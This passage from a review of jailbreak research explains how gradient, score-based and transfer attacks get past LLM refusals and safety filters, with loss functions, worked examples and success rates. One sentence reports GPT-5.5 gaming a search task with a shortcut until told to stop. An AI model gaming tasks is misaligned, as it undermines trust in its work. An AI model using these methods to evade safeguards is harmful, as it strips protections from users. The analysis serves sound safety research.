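The winning algorithms mostly recombine ideas from earlier attacks. The best one from the first run ranks candidates as TAO-Attack does, but replaces the current gradient with a running average over past steps, an idea from the earlier attack MAC. It changes two tokens at a time for most of the search and one at a time near the end. The best one from a second run builds on GCG. It tries merging several good swaps into one candidate, and occasionally scrambles part of its best suffix to escape a dead end.

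Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. They think their set-up may be partly responsible, because the agent could learn only from complete attack runs. They treat the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

The library clearly supplied the parts, but how much it contributed to the 80% is unknown. The researchers tested agents that started from GCG alone, but only on the simpler task of finding a suffix that makes a model output ten random tokens, not on the safeguard.

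The random-token task also gives the clearest numbers on overfitting in the older methods. The researchers tuned 25 of them with a standard tuning program, running 100 trials for each on Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning ADC, a continuous-relaxation attack, cut its loss on new targets from 8.62 to 5.24 on that model but raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. The tuned TAO-Attack was also slightly worse than the original when averaged over five models.

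The agent's algorithms transferred better on average. The two best had an average loss of 1.85 across the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. On Llama-2-7B, however, both did slightly worse than untuned GCG.

The approach works with more than one agent. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reached a loss of 0.24 on new random targets for Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 0.26. GPT-5.5 did worse, at 2.10, but still beat the best tuned older method's 2.45. It had first used a shortcut, putting the target tokens in the input at the start of the search, and the researchers told it to stop.

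Algorithms from this task also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. The best ones forced it to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. Each suffix still came from a search that used Meta-SecAlign's own gradients, so this was not a transfer attack. The suffixes were tested as token sequences, and some may not work when typed as text.

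### What the safeguard result covers

The 80% is an evasion rate, and the experiment did not measure harmful answers because there was no protected model behind the classifier. Panfilov and colleagues reason that an attacker may already have a jailbreak for the model and need only a way past the filter. That is plausible, but the jailbreak and the method of evading the filter have to work in the same prompt. The suffixes that evaded GPT-OSS-Safeguard were also largely unreadable, so a second filter that blocks improbable text might catch them, as one caught GCG's suffixes in tests by Turbal and colleagues.

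OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) provides little evidence about this kind of attack. It reports jailbreak results for the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. In the test closest to forcing a verdict, ordinary user messages, written without gradients, were meant to make the model output "access granted" against its instructions. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from.

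### Refusal as a classifier inside the model

The same change of objective can work on a model's own refusals. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that safety training builds a classifier into the model that separates requests to refuse from requests to answer. If so, an attacker could extract an approximation of this classifier and attack the approximation instead of the full model.

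A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers kept only the first part of the stack and took the activations h at the last token of the request. They then trained a small classification head on them:

C(h) = 1/(1 + e^−(A·h + b))

The researchers trained only the weights A and the constant b. The labels recorded whether the model refused or complied, even when it was wrong to do so, because the aim was to copy the model's behaviour rather than to judge harm correctly. The result resembles an activation probe, but it includes the layers beneath the probe so that gradients can flow back to the input tokens.

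To measure agreement, they used the F₁ score, with refusal as the positive class:

F₁ = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of refusals the extracted classifier predicted correctly, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of refusals it missed. For example, 80 correct predictions, 20 false alarms and 20 misses give an F₁ of 0.8. On four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best extracted classifiers scored above 0.8 using only 20% of the model's layers.

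That figure somewhat overstates how well the small extracts work. They needed more layers to do as well on a different set of requests from the one used in training. For Gemma, reaching an F₁ of 0.9 took about half the model instead of a fifth. Similarly, prompts that had jailbroken the full model did not consistently fool the extracts until those included at least half of the layers.

High agreement does not prove that the model relies on the same features when it refuses, because a simple classifier can pick up a pattern that merely accompanies refusal. The attack is a better test because it shows whether an input changed to flip the extracted classifier also flips the full model.

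The researchers ran GCG against the extracted classifiers with a loss that rewards misclassification, then gave the resulting prompts to the full models. When they attacked half of Llama 2, the full model complied with 70% of harmful requests, compared with 22% when they ran GCG on the whole model. Attacking half of the model also took about 350 seconds per prompt instead of 850, and used 14 GB of graphics memory instead of 31 GB.

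They attribute the higher success rate mainly to the objective. GCG's usual loss rewards one agreeing sentence, although a model can comply in countless ways. An invented case shows how this can mislead the search:

| Suffix | Probability of the target sentence | Probability of any compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A is four times as likely as B to get compliance, but GCG ranks B higher because its loss is lower (3.0 against 3.9). A loss based on the decision to refuse would rank A higher.

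Llama 2 shows the largest gain, but the other models had less room for one because GCG on the whole model already worked on 91% of requests for Granite and 94% for Qwen2.5. For Llama 2 it worked on 22%, compared with the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used a different test of success and ran 250 steps, half as many as Zou and colleagues. A longer direct search might have reduced the gain.

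That test was a classifier that separates refusals from compliant responses but doesn't check whether the compliant ones contain anything harmful. As with keyword matching, some of the 70% may be empty or useless answers. The experiment had no separate filter, and Panfilov and colleagues attacked a filter with no model behind it, so neither study tested an attack on a model and a filter together.

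### Who deploys a published classifier unchanged

Both attacks need access to model weights. Claudini's algorithms use gradients from the classifier itself, and the extracted classifiers consist of layers copied from the model under attack. Only the developer of a closed system can run either attack on its models.

An outsider does have this access if an organisation deploys a published safety model without changing it. The attacker can download the same model and run the whole search in private, so the organisation sees only the finished prompt. If the organisation has retrained the model, its weights differ from the published ones, and a suffix found on the published version may not work.

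Having the same weights as the deployed model may not be enough to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard, because the loss also depends on the deployer's written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells deployers to write their own categories, definitions and thresholds. An attacker who doesn't know the policy would have to guess it, and a suffix optimized against the guess might fail under the real policy.

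OpenAI says its own products use a different arrangement, with an internal model called Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology, small and fast classifiers first select the content for it to review. On an internal test of whether a model applies several policies correctly at once, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, compared with 43.6% for the published 20-billion-parameter model. The two models share a training approach, but Claudini's 80% does not measure ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI names SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord as early testers of the published models, but this does not show that any of them deployed one unchanged.

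Gradient attacks on a public filter matter most when the model it protects is closed, because an attacker can download an open model and run it without the filter. With a closed model, the filter may be the only part of the system whose gradients an outsider can compute, and defeating it removes one of the two barriers. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to release their safeguard models, or close relatives of them, either as open weights or through a moderation service.

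However, an attacker may not need gradients to get past a published classifier. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten published classifiers, from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and NVIDIA, on 1,445 prompts. All ten did worse on new attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the benchmark prompts to 33.8% on the new attacks. Two others sometimes wrote harmful content instead of blocking the request.

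## Experiments that search with scores returned by an API

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can still run an automatic search if the system returns a score showing how close each attempt came to succeeding. Some companies have returned such scores through their APIs (application programming interfaces), which let other programs use a model. The main experiments with these scores date from 2024, and the OpenAI models they targeted have since been retired.

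### Replacing the gradient with queries

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending image classifiers, describes two ways to attack with scores alone. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in the score by the size of the step. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 lowers the score from 0.800 to 0.798, the slope for that pixel is about −0.2. The attacker can also use random search, which makes random changes and keeps each one only if it improves the score.

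*Random Logit Scaling* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) deal with attacks that need only the scores an API returns.

Random search suits text better, because nobody can change a word by 0.01. Suppose a filter blocks any text that scores above 0.5. An attacker starts from a text that scores 0.91 and tries five random word swaps:

| Attempt | Score | Attacker's choice | Decision |
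|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.91 | | blocked |
| Swap 1 | 0.94 | undo | blocked |
| Swap 2 | 0.83 | keep | blocked |
| Swap 3 | 0.85 | undo | blocked |
| Swap 4 | 0.62 | keep | blocked |
| Swap 5 | 0.44 | keep | not blocked |

Someone who saw only the filter's decisions would have had no reason to keep swaps 2 and 4, and swap 5 might not have worked without them. The search uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. It would make the same choices if the filter returned the square of each score.

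A score is of little use, however, if none of the changes the attacker tries can lower it enough. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested this on a classifier that judges whether jailbreaks have succeeded. A search that used the classifier's probability to choose among a fixed set of wrappers (text placed around the response) changed the verdict in 1 of 15 cases. GCG, which uses gradients and could choose any tokens for a 20-token suffix, changed it in 21 of 30. Because the two attacks also differed in the changes they could make, the gap does not measure the value of gradients.

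### Greedy Coordinate Query

GCG needs gradients only to shortlist token swaps. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), which replaces that step and gets the candidates' losses from the target's API. GCQ has two versions.

The first version uses a surrogate model, which the paper calls a proxy, to do the shortlisting on the attacker's own computer. Each round goes as follows:

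1. Take the best prompt from a list of the most promising ones so far.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with one random token changed.
3. Compute the loss of every copy on the proxy and select the few with the lowest.
4. Query the target to get its loss for those few.
5. Add each one that beats the worst prompt on the list, and drop that worst prompt.

In the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the proxy scored 8,192 copies in each round, and the attack sent only 32 to the target. The list also saves queries. The loss of a long output is the sum of its tokens' losses, so the attack can stop adding once the total exceeds the loss of every prompt on the list, which cut costs by about 30%.

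Unlike a transfer attack, GCQ uses the target's own loss to choose which prompts to keep. Hayase and colleagues compared the two, with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as the proxy and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the target. Suffixes that GCG had optimized only on the proxy produced none of the wanted strings on the target. GCQ produced 38.8% of them, but its query limit was nearly 400 times that of the GPT-3.5 experiment.

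The second version has no proxy. A purely random search would waste many queries, so each round first tries one random replacement at every position, then tries further tokens only at the position where the loss fell most.

On Vicuna-7B, choosing positions this way while still using gradients roughly halved the number of queries GCG needed. Without gradients, the attack still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. Much of the advantage therefore came from choosing better positions, though the gradient also helped somewhat.

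### Exact strings from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

The team used the proxy version to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI text-completion model, output each of the 574 harmful strings in AdvBench word for word. The proxy was Mistral 7B, an open model with no safety training. A jailbreak built only on Mistral 7B would have been unlikely to transfer, because that model has no refusals to overcome.

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, which often did not include the ones the attack needed. Another feature let customers raise the probability of a chosen token, and researchers combined the two to work out the missing values. OpenAI blocked this method in March 2024, though a much more expensive one still worked that May.

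| Spending limit per string | Strings produced |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt only | 161 of 574 (28%) |
| 10 cents | 79.6% |
| 20 cents | 86.0% |

The whole experiment cost $80, or about 14 cents per string. The attack relied heavily on its starting prompt, which repeated the wanted string until it filled the 20 tokens available. The model tended to continue the repetition, and this was enough to produce 161 strings (first row). The search produced about 72% of the other 413 within 10 cents and 81% within 20 cents. When the team started from random tokens instead, the attack worked on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

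The attack produced 97.9% of the strings of 20 tokens or fewer, but did much worse on longer ones, which did not fit in the prompt even once. When the team retried 39 failures with a 40-token prompt and a limit of $2 each, all 39 succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents.

Because the test required an exact match, these figures measure control over the model's output, not whether that output gave harmful help. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring harmful help. It describes a similar attack, developed at the same time, that also used a proxy and log-probabilities returned by the API, but its targets included two versions of the GPT-3.5 Turbo chat model. Two of the researchers read each response and counted it as a success only if it was clearly harmful and could help the attacker.

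The attack succeeded on 84% of 50 requests against the older version and 74% against the newer one, with at most 25,000 queries per request. Only 6 of the 37 successes on the newer version began with the exact opening the search was targeting. The log-probability of that opening was still a useful guide, even though the model usually agreed in other words.

### Category scores from text-moderation-007

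A moderation service can provide the loss more directly. OpenAI's text-moderation-007 scored a text from 0 to 1 for each category of harmful content and flagged each category whose score exceeded its threshold. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds.

Hayase and colleagues used the sum of the category scores as the loss, so they did not need to know the thresholds:

L(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₖ(x)

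The sum is an imperfect guide because it can fall while one category's score rises. If two categories go from 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.82 and 0.10, the sum falls from 1.10 to 0.92, but the first category has moved further from passing. In practice, lowering the sum usually cleared every flag.

The team attacked the service without a proxy, adding a suffix to each of the same 574 strings. An attack succeeded if the service did not flag the resulting text. They tried both a separate suffix for each string and a universal suffix, which they trained on 20 strings and tested on the other 554. Each request to the API could contain 32 texts.

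| Attack | Suffix length | Requests used in the search | Texts with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| New suffix for each text | 5 tokens | 10 per text | 83.8% |
| New suffix for each text | 20 tokens | 10 per text | 91.4% |
| One universal suffix | 5 tokens | 40,000 in total | 94.8% |
| One universal suffix | 20 tokens | 2,000 in total | 99.2% |

The 2,000 requests in the last row amount to 64,000 scored texts. That is a large number, but the attacker runs the search only once and can then add the suffix to new texts.

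The service did not flag 197 of the 574 strings (34%) even without a suffix. If the rates for individual suffixes cover all 574 strings and those 197 stayed unflagged, 5-token suffixes got about 75% of the originally flagged strings past the service, and 20-token suffixes got about 87% past it. The correction hardly changes the 99.2% figure, because at that rate only four or five of the 554 texts were still flagged.

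The same attack also worked on Llama Guard, using its scores but not its gradients. After 320 queries per text, 59% of the texts passed with a 5-token suffix and 87% with a 20-token one. With the same number of queries, the rates for OpenAI's service were 84% and 91%, and the gap narrowed as the search went on.

Both results are evasion rates, measured with no chatbot behind the filter. The harmful text before the suffix is unchanged, so a person could still read it, which matters if the filter screens posts on a website.

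Both OpenAI services returned slightly different scores when sent the same input repeatedly. Over 1,000 queries with the same prompt, the loss from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.068. The losses of the best and worst prompts on GCQ's list usually differed by at least 3, so the noise was too small to hide which changes were improvements. The moderation scores varied even less.

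### What an attack loses without gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues measured what gradients add by removing them from an improved version of GCG. After 1,000 steps with gradients, the attack made Llama-2-7B produce the exact agreeing opening for 94% of requests, compared with 78% without gradients. The researchers concluded that gradients are "only moderately useful" for this kind of attack.

The original GCG reached 56%, but that comparison provides little evidence about gradients because the biggest improvement came from a formatting detail. Llama 2 is very likely to begin its replies with a space, and changing the target opening to allow for that space raised the rate from 56% to 76% without any other change.

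The same researchers also tested how much a proxy helps when the target returns only limited log-probabilities. They attacked Llama-2-7B as if it were behind OpenAI's API, with 25,000 queries per request. The attack succeeded on 48% of requests with a proxy and 26% without one. The attack without a proxy cost less per success, an estimated $0.60 instead of $1.54, because the attacker didn't have to run a second model.

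Gradients may matter even less for some targets. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, such as an email. On a Qwen model, a version of GCG that picked replacement tokens at random did about as well as the standard version, and sometimes better, though it still compared the candidates' losses.

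*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reported a larger advantage for a search without gradients. Its attack, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), uses only the model's output probabilities. On Llama 2, RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 43.9% for GCG. On Llama 3, the rates were 92.7% for RAILS and 9.0% for GCG.

RAILS starts from a random-search loop. In each round it makes 1,024 random changes to the suffix, computes the loss of each result and continues from the best. RAILS adds a stricter loss and a different way to choose the final prompts.

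The usual loss gives a prompt credit for later tokens of the agreeing opening even if the model would never produce the first one. Take an opening of three tokens and two prompts:

| Prompt | Probabilities of the three tokens | Usual loss (average) | Would the model write the opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.41 | No, another first token is more likely |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.65 | Yes, each token is the most likely one |

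The usual loss ranks A higher. The stricter loss sets the loss on every token after the first mismatch to a large constant (100 in the experiments). A's average loss then rises to about 67, while B's stays at 0.65. RAILS combines the two losses, with a weight of 0.9 on the stricter one.

After the search, RAILS takes 50 prompts with low losses and 50 from different stages of the search. It gets the model's full answer to each and uses a classifier to keep the prompts that produced harmful content. It then makes its final attempt with up to 20 of them.

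The 90.2% and the 43.9% do not come from a matched test. Nurlanov and colleagues took GCG's figure from earlier papers, while RAILS had up to 20 final tries. They also ran a fairer comparison on Llama 2, with 250,000 loss evaluations and a 20-token suffix for each attack:

| Attack | Success rate on Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% |
| RAILS, search loop only | 42% |
| RAILS, full method with one final try | 78% |
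| RAILS, full method with up to 20 tries | 80% |

The search loop alone matched GCG within the margin of error. Removing the stricter loss from the full method lowered its success rate only to 77%, so most of the gain came from choosing prompts by the answers they produced. GCG lacked that step in this comparison and might also have improved with it. The result supports the claim that a search can work without gradients, but not that it works better because it lacks them.

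RAILS also ran on open-weight models, so the researchers could read every output probability without relying on a company's API. No separate filter checked the inputs or outputs. In a separate test with a perplexity filter that blocked 5% of real user prompts, RAILS succeeded on 38% of requests and GCG on 14%. A version of RAILS that attacks closed models relies on transfer.

### A training loss that worked as a score

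In all of these experiments, the attacker had a score but no gradient. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) also tested what happens when the score is useless.

The researchers got their scores from a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model further on their own examples. The service reports a training loss so that customers can tell whether the training is working. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the output in the customer's examples, so an attacker can also use it to check whether a prompt is bringing the model closer to a chosen output. The researchers found that the loss Google's service reported for its Gemini models was noisy but still good enough to guide a search.

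One experiment used losses returned by an API to search for prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Its 40 test cases came from a public benchmark of handwritten injections, and the search added tokens around each one. A control experiment ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Target | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
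| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

Random numbers gave a large improvement because the researchers tested the prompt from each round of the search and counted the best result for each case. An attacker who makes enough random changes will sometimes find a good one by luck. The reported losses added about another 21 percentage points on each model, slightly more than half of the total gain. Comparing only with the original injections would have made the losses look about twice as useful as they were.

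The attack took about 15 hours per case on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues told Google about it in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the settings that the attack depended on, so that an attacker could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs. The researchers point out that such limits also make the service less useful to ordinary customers, who use the same settings and losses to train their models well.

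Fine-tuning has since become harder to get for other reasons. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, the Gemini API has had no model that supports fine-tuning since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025. Google still offered fine-tuning through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Its notice does not give security as a reason.

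### Which numbers are still available

The two OpenAI models that GCQ attacked are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments on the same services. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of October 27, 2025 for text-moderation-007 and September 28, 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

OpenAI's current moderation tool, omni-moderation, still returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category. OpenAI offers it free to developers for screening content in their own applications, and tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision". If an application blocked content on these scores alone, an attacker could query the same tool directly and see scores that the application never shows.

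*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested omni-moderation and two other commercial services with simple image changes chosen without using scores. It found weaknesses at more than one provider and warns against using such services as the only defense. The GCQ results on text-moderation-007 do not show how well a score-guided search for text suffixes would work on omni-moderation, which is a different model.

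The experiments show that an attacker does not need a model's weights if the system returns a number that reliably ranks attempts. That number can be a log-probability, a category score or a training loss meant for another purpose. But the researchers got their numbers from developer tools or from models they ran themselves, not from a filter guarding a company's chatbot, so the results do not show that current safeguards leak such a number.

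Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that even when an API withholds scores, a model's ordinary text replies can reveal enough about its preferences to guide a search. Their paper, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, describes scores as "rarely available in practice".

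## Experiments that build an attack on one model and try it on another

A transfer attack is the usual way to try a laboratory attack on a closed model that gives outsiders neither gradients nor scores. The attacker runs the whole search on a surrogate model, so the target's operator never sees the search. But the attacker gets no feedback from the target while building the prompt, so the attack works only if the surrogate shares the target's weaknesses.

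### What a surrogate has to share

The invented three-word classifier from the start can serve as a surrogate. An attacker who reads its weights will replace the first and second words, which brings the score below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the attacker then sends the changed text to one of two targets that look for the same words, with the same constant, but weigh the words differently:

| Classifier | Weights | Original score | Score after the swaps | Decision |
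|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 3.6, 2.5, 0.7 | 0.995 | 0.310 | not blocked |
| Target A | 3.0, 2.8, 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.354 | not blocked |
| Target B | 0.8, 1.1, 4.0 | 0.988 | 0.924 | blocked |

All three models block the original text, so an attacker who sees only "blocked" can't tell which words each one relies on. The swaps work on target A because it relies mostly on the same two words as the model used to build the attack. They fail on target B because it relies on the third word.

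Something similar seems to hold for language models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. They also retrained a source model using only the target's answers to harmless prompts, and attacks built on the retrained model transferred better.

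Another approach is to attack several surrogates at once and minimize a weighted sum of their losses:

L(x) = w₁L₁(x) + w₂L₂(x) + … + wₙLₙ(x)

A prompt that exploits a quirk of one surrogate lowers only one term of the sum. GCG can easily combine surrogates only if they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because it adds up their gradients for the same token. RAILS, the random search from Nurlanov and colleagues, uses no gradients, so each surrogate can keep its own tokenizer. It gives more weight to surrogates that the prompt has not yet jailbroken.

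### The GCG results of 2023

Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. These results made transfer attacks well known, but the models tested are now several generations old.

The team built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They optimized each suffix over 25 requests and tried it on 388 others.

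| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The 84% comes from the paper's introduction, which doesn't separate the two GPT models. In the detailed results, GPT-4's rate was always far below that. The last row also makes the attack look more successful, because it counts a request as a success if any of the three short suffixes, or a long one that joined them, worked. For PaLM-2, the team drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if even one was harmful.

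The results depended heavily on the choice of surrogates. The suffix built with Guanaco worked on 37.6% of requests to Claude 1, compared with 2.6% for the better Vicuna suffix, but it did slightly worse than the Vicuna suffix on GPT-4. The long suffix worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of requests to GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

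Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT outputs, which made it in some sense a copy of the target. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its copy than between independent models. The team proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. Angell and colleagues later found that training on the target's answers increased transfer, which supports this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attack also worked on PaLM-2, which had no such link to Vicuna that the team knew of.

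Claude 2's low rate has more than one possible cause. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface often returned no answer, apparently because a content filter had rejected the request before it reached the model. Claude's API had no such filter. They did get Claude 2 to give a harmful answer by combining a suffix with a manually written word game, but that attack was not fully automatic.

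A suffix can also overfit the surrogate models. During the 500-step search, the success rate on the closed models rose for roughly the first half and then started to fall, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. An attacker who watches only the surrogate loss would not notice that the suffix was getting worse on the closed models.

The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their examples to stop working. The rates are therefore best read as describing the models as they were in mid-2023.

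### Why exact strings did not transfer

Hayase and colleagues tried the same kind of transfer with a stricter goal. They required the target to output a chosen harmful string word for word. GCG suffixes built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna produced none of the strings on the 7-billion-parameter version. Suffixes built on the smaller Vicuna also failed every time on the larger one, on Mistral 7B and on Gemma 2 2B.

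The difference lies mostly in the goal. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any of a huge number of compliant answers, but an attack that aims for an exact string works only if the model gets every token right. The models are unlikely to be the main reason, since in 2023 suffixes built on Vicuna-7B to overcome refusals nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models too.

Suppose a transferred suffix gives the target model an 80% chance of producing each correct token, provided the earlier ones were correct. The harmful strings in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so the chance of getting all 16 right is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Small differences between surrogate and target compound over the length of the string, though they might not matter for an ordinary jailbreak.

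Transfer attacks on image classifiers show the same pattern. They often produce a wrong label but rarely the specific one the attacker wants. Hayase and colleagues gave this as one reason to query the target directly, as their attack did with log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Their four zeros all come from open models, so they don't measure transfer to GPT-3.5, and they are weak evidence about ordinary jailbreaks.

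### Newer attacks on old targets

Two attacks published in 2026 improved on GCG's transfer rates, but the researchers tested them on closed models that were already old.

The first is TAO-Attack. Xu and colleagues built a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B with each of three methods and tried it on four closed models:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
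| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The better search made a large difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo and very little on the other three models. The test set also included the 25 requests used to build the suffix, which may have raised the rates somewhat. The suffix, built on one small model, seems to have transferred well to GPT-3.5 Turbo but poorly to later models.

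Nurlanov and colleagues tested whether a more varied set of surrogates would help. They tried up to 20 prompts for each request on Gemini 1.5 Pro and the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
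| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Using three surrogates clearly helped on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, but the GPT-4 Turbo results are harder to interpret. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0% when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 as a surrogate, which Nurlanov and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of tokenizers. The same replacement lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 82.9% to 61.0%, so the best results on the two GPT models come from different sets of surrogates.

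Llama 3's vocabulary contains all of the tokens that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, while Llama 2's contains only 14% of them. This could help a suffix reach GPT-4 Turbo as the same tokens that the search tested. But the two GPT models share that vocabulary, and only one of them became easier to attack, so the tokenizer alone can't explain the change. If the test set had 41 requests, which would fit the percentages, successes on GPT-4 Turbo rose only from five to nine.

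The study found another sign of overfitting. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used to build them, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. A longer suffix lets the search exploit more details specific to the surrogate.

### Tests on more recent models

The strongest evidence of transfer to recent closed models comes from an attack that uses no gradients or log-probabilities. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) searched for invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. They built these conversations on open-weight models, and a language model graded each full answer from 0 to 5 for harm. They then took 40 attacks that had scored 5 on GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

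A score of 4 or more counted as a success and meant that a competent person could carry out the instructions with modest extra research or skill. A score of 0 meant a full refusal or a safe answer.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 25 of 40 |

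GPT-4o mini was already old when the study appeared in May 2026, but the other targets were fairly recent. The 70% success rate on GPT-5 shows that transfer remained a problem after 2023. It is much weaker evidence about gradient attacks, since the search needed only the surrogate's answers and a judge.

Two features of the test may have raised the rates. First, the 40 attacks had already achieved the highest score on the surrogate, GPT-OSS-120B, so the 70% is a share of successful attacks rather than of all harmful requests. The search reached that score on the surrogate for 72% of requests. Second, GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge, and the researchers left checks by people and by other judges to future work.

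The paper attributes the gap between Claude and the other models to differences in safety training. That may be right, but the experiment recorded only the final answers, so it can't distinguish a model's own refusals from the effects of any filter the provider runs alongside it.

The same study tested transfer among four open models. Each row gives the model on which the team built the attacks, and each column the model on which they tried them:

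| Built on | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks built on GPT-OSS-120B, the hardest of the four models to jailbreak, often worked on the others, but few attacks built on the others worked on it. Size doesn't fully explain this, since only 8% of attacks built on Llama 3.1 70B worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which is less than a third its size. A surrogate that is hard to jailbreak seems more useful than one that is merely large, perhaps because attacks that get past strong refusals rely less on weaknesses specific to one model.

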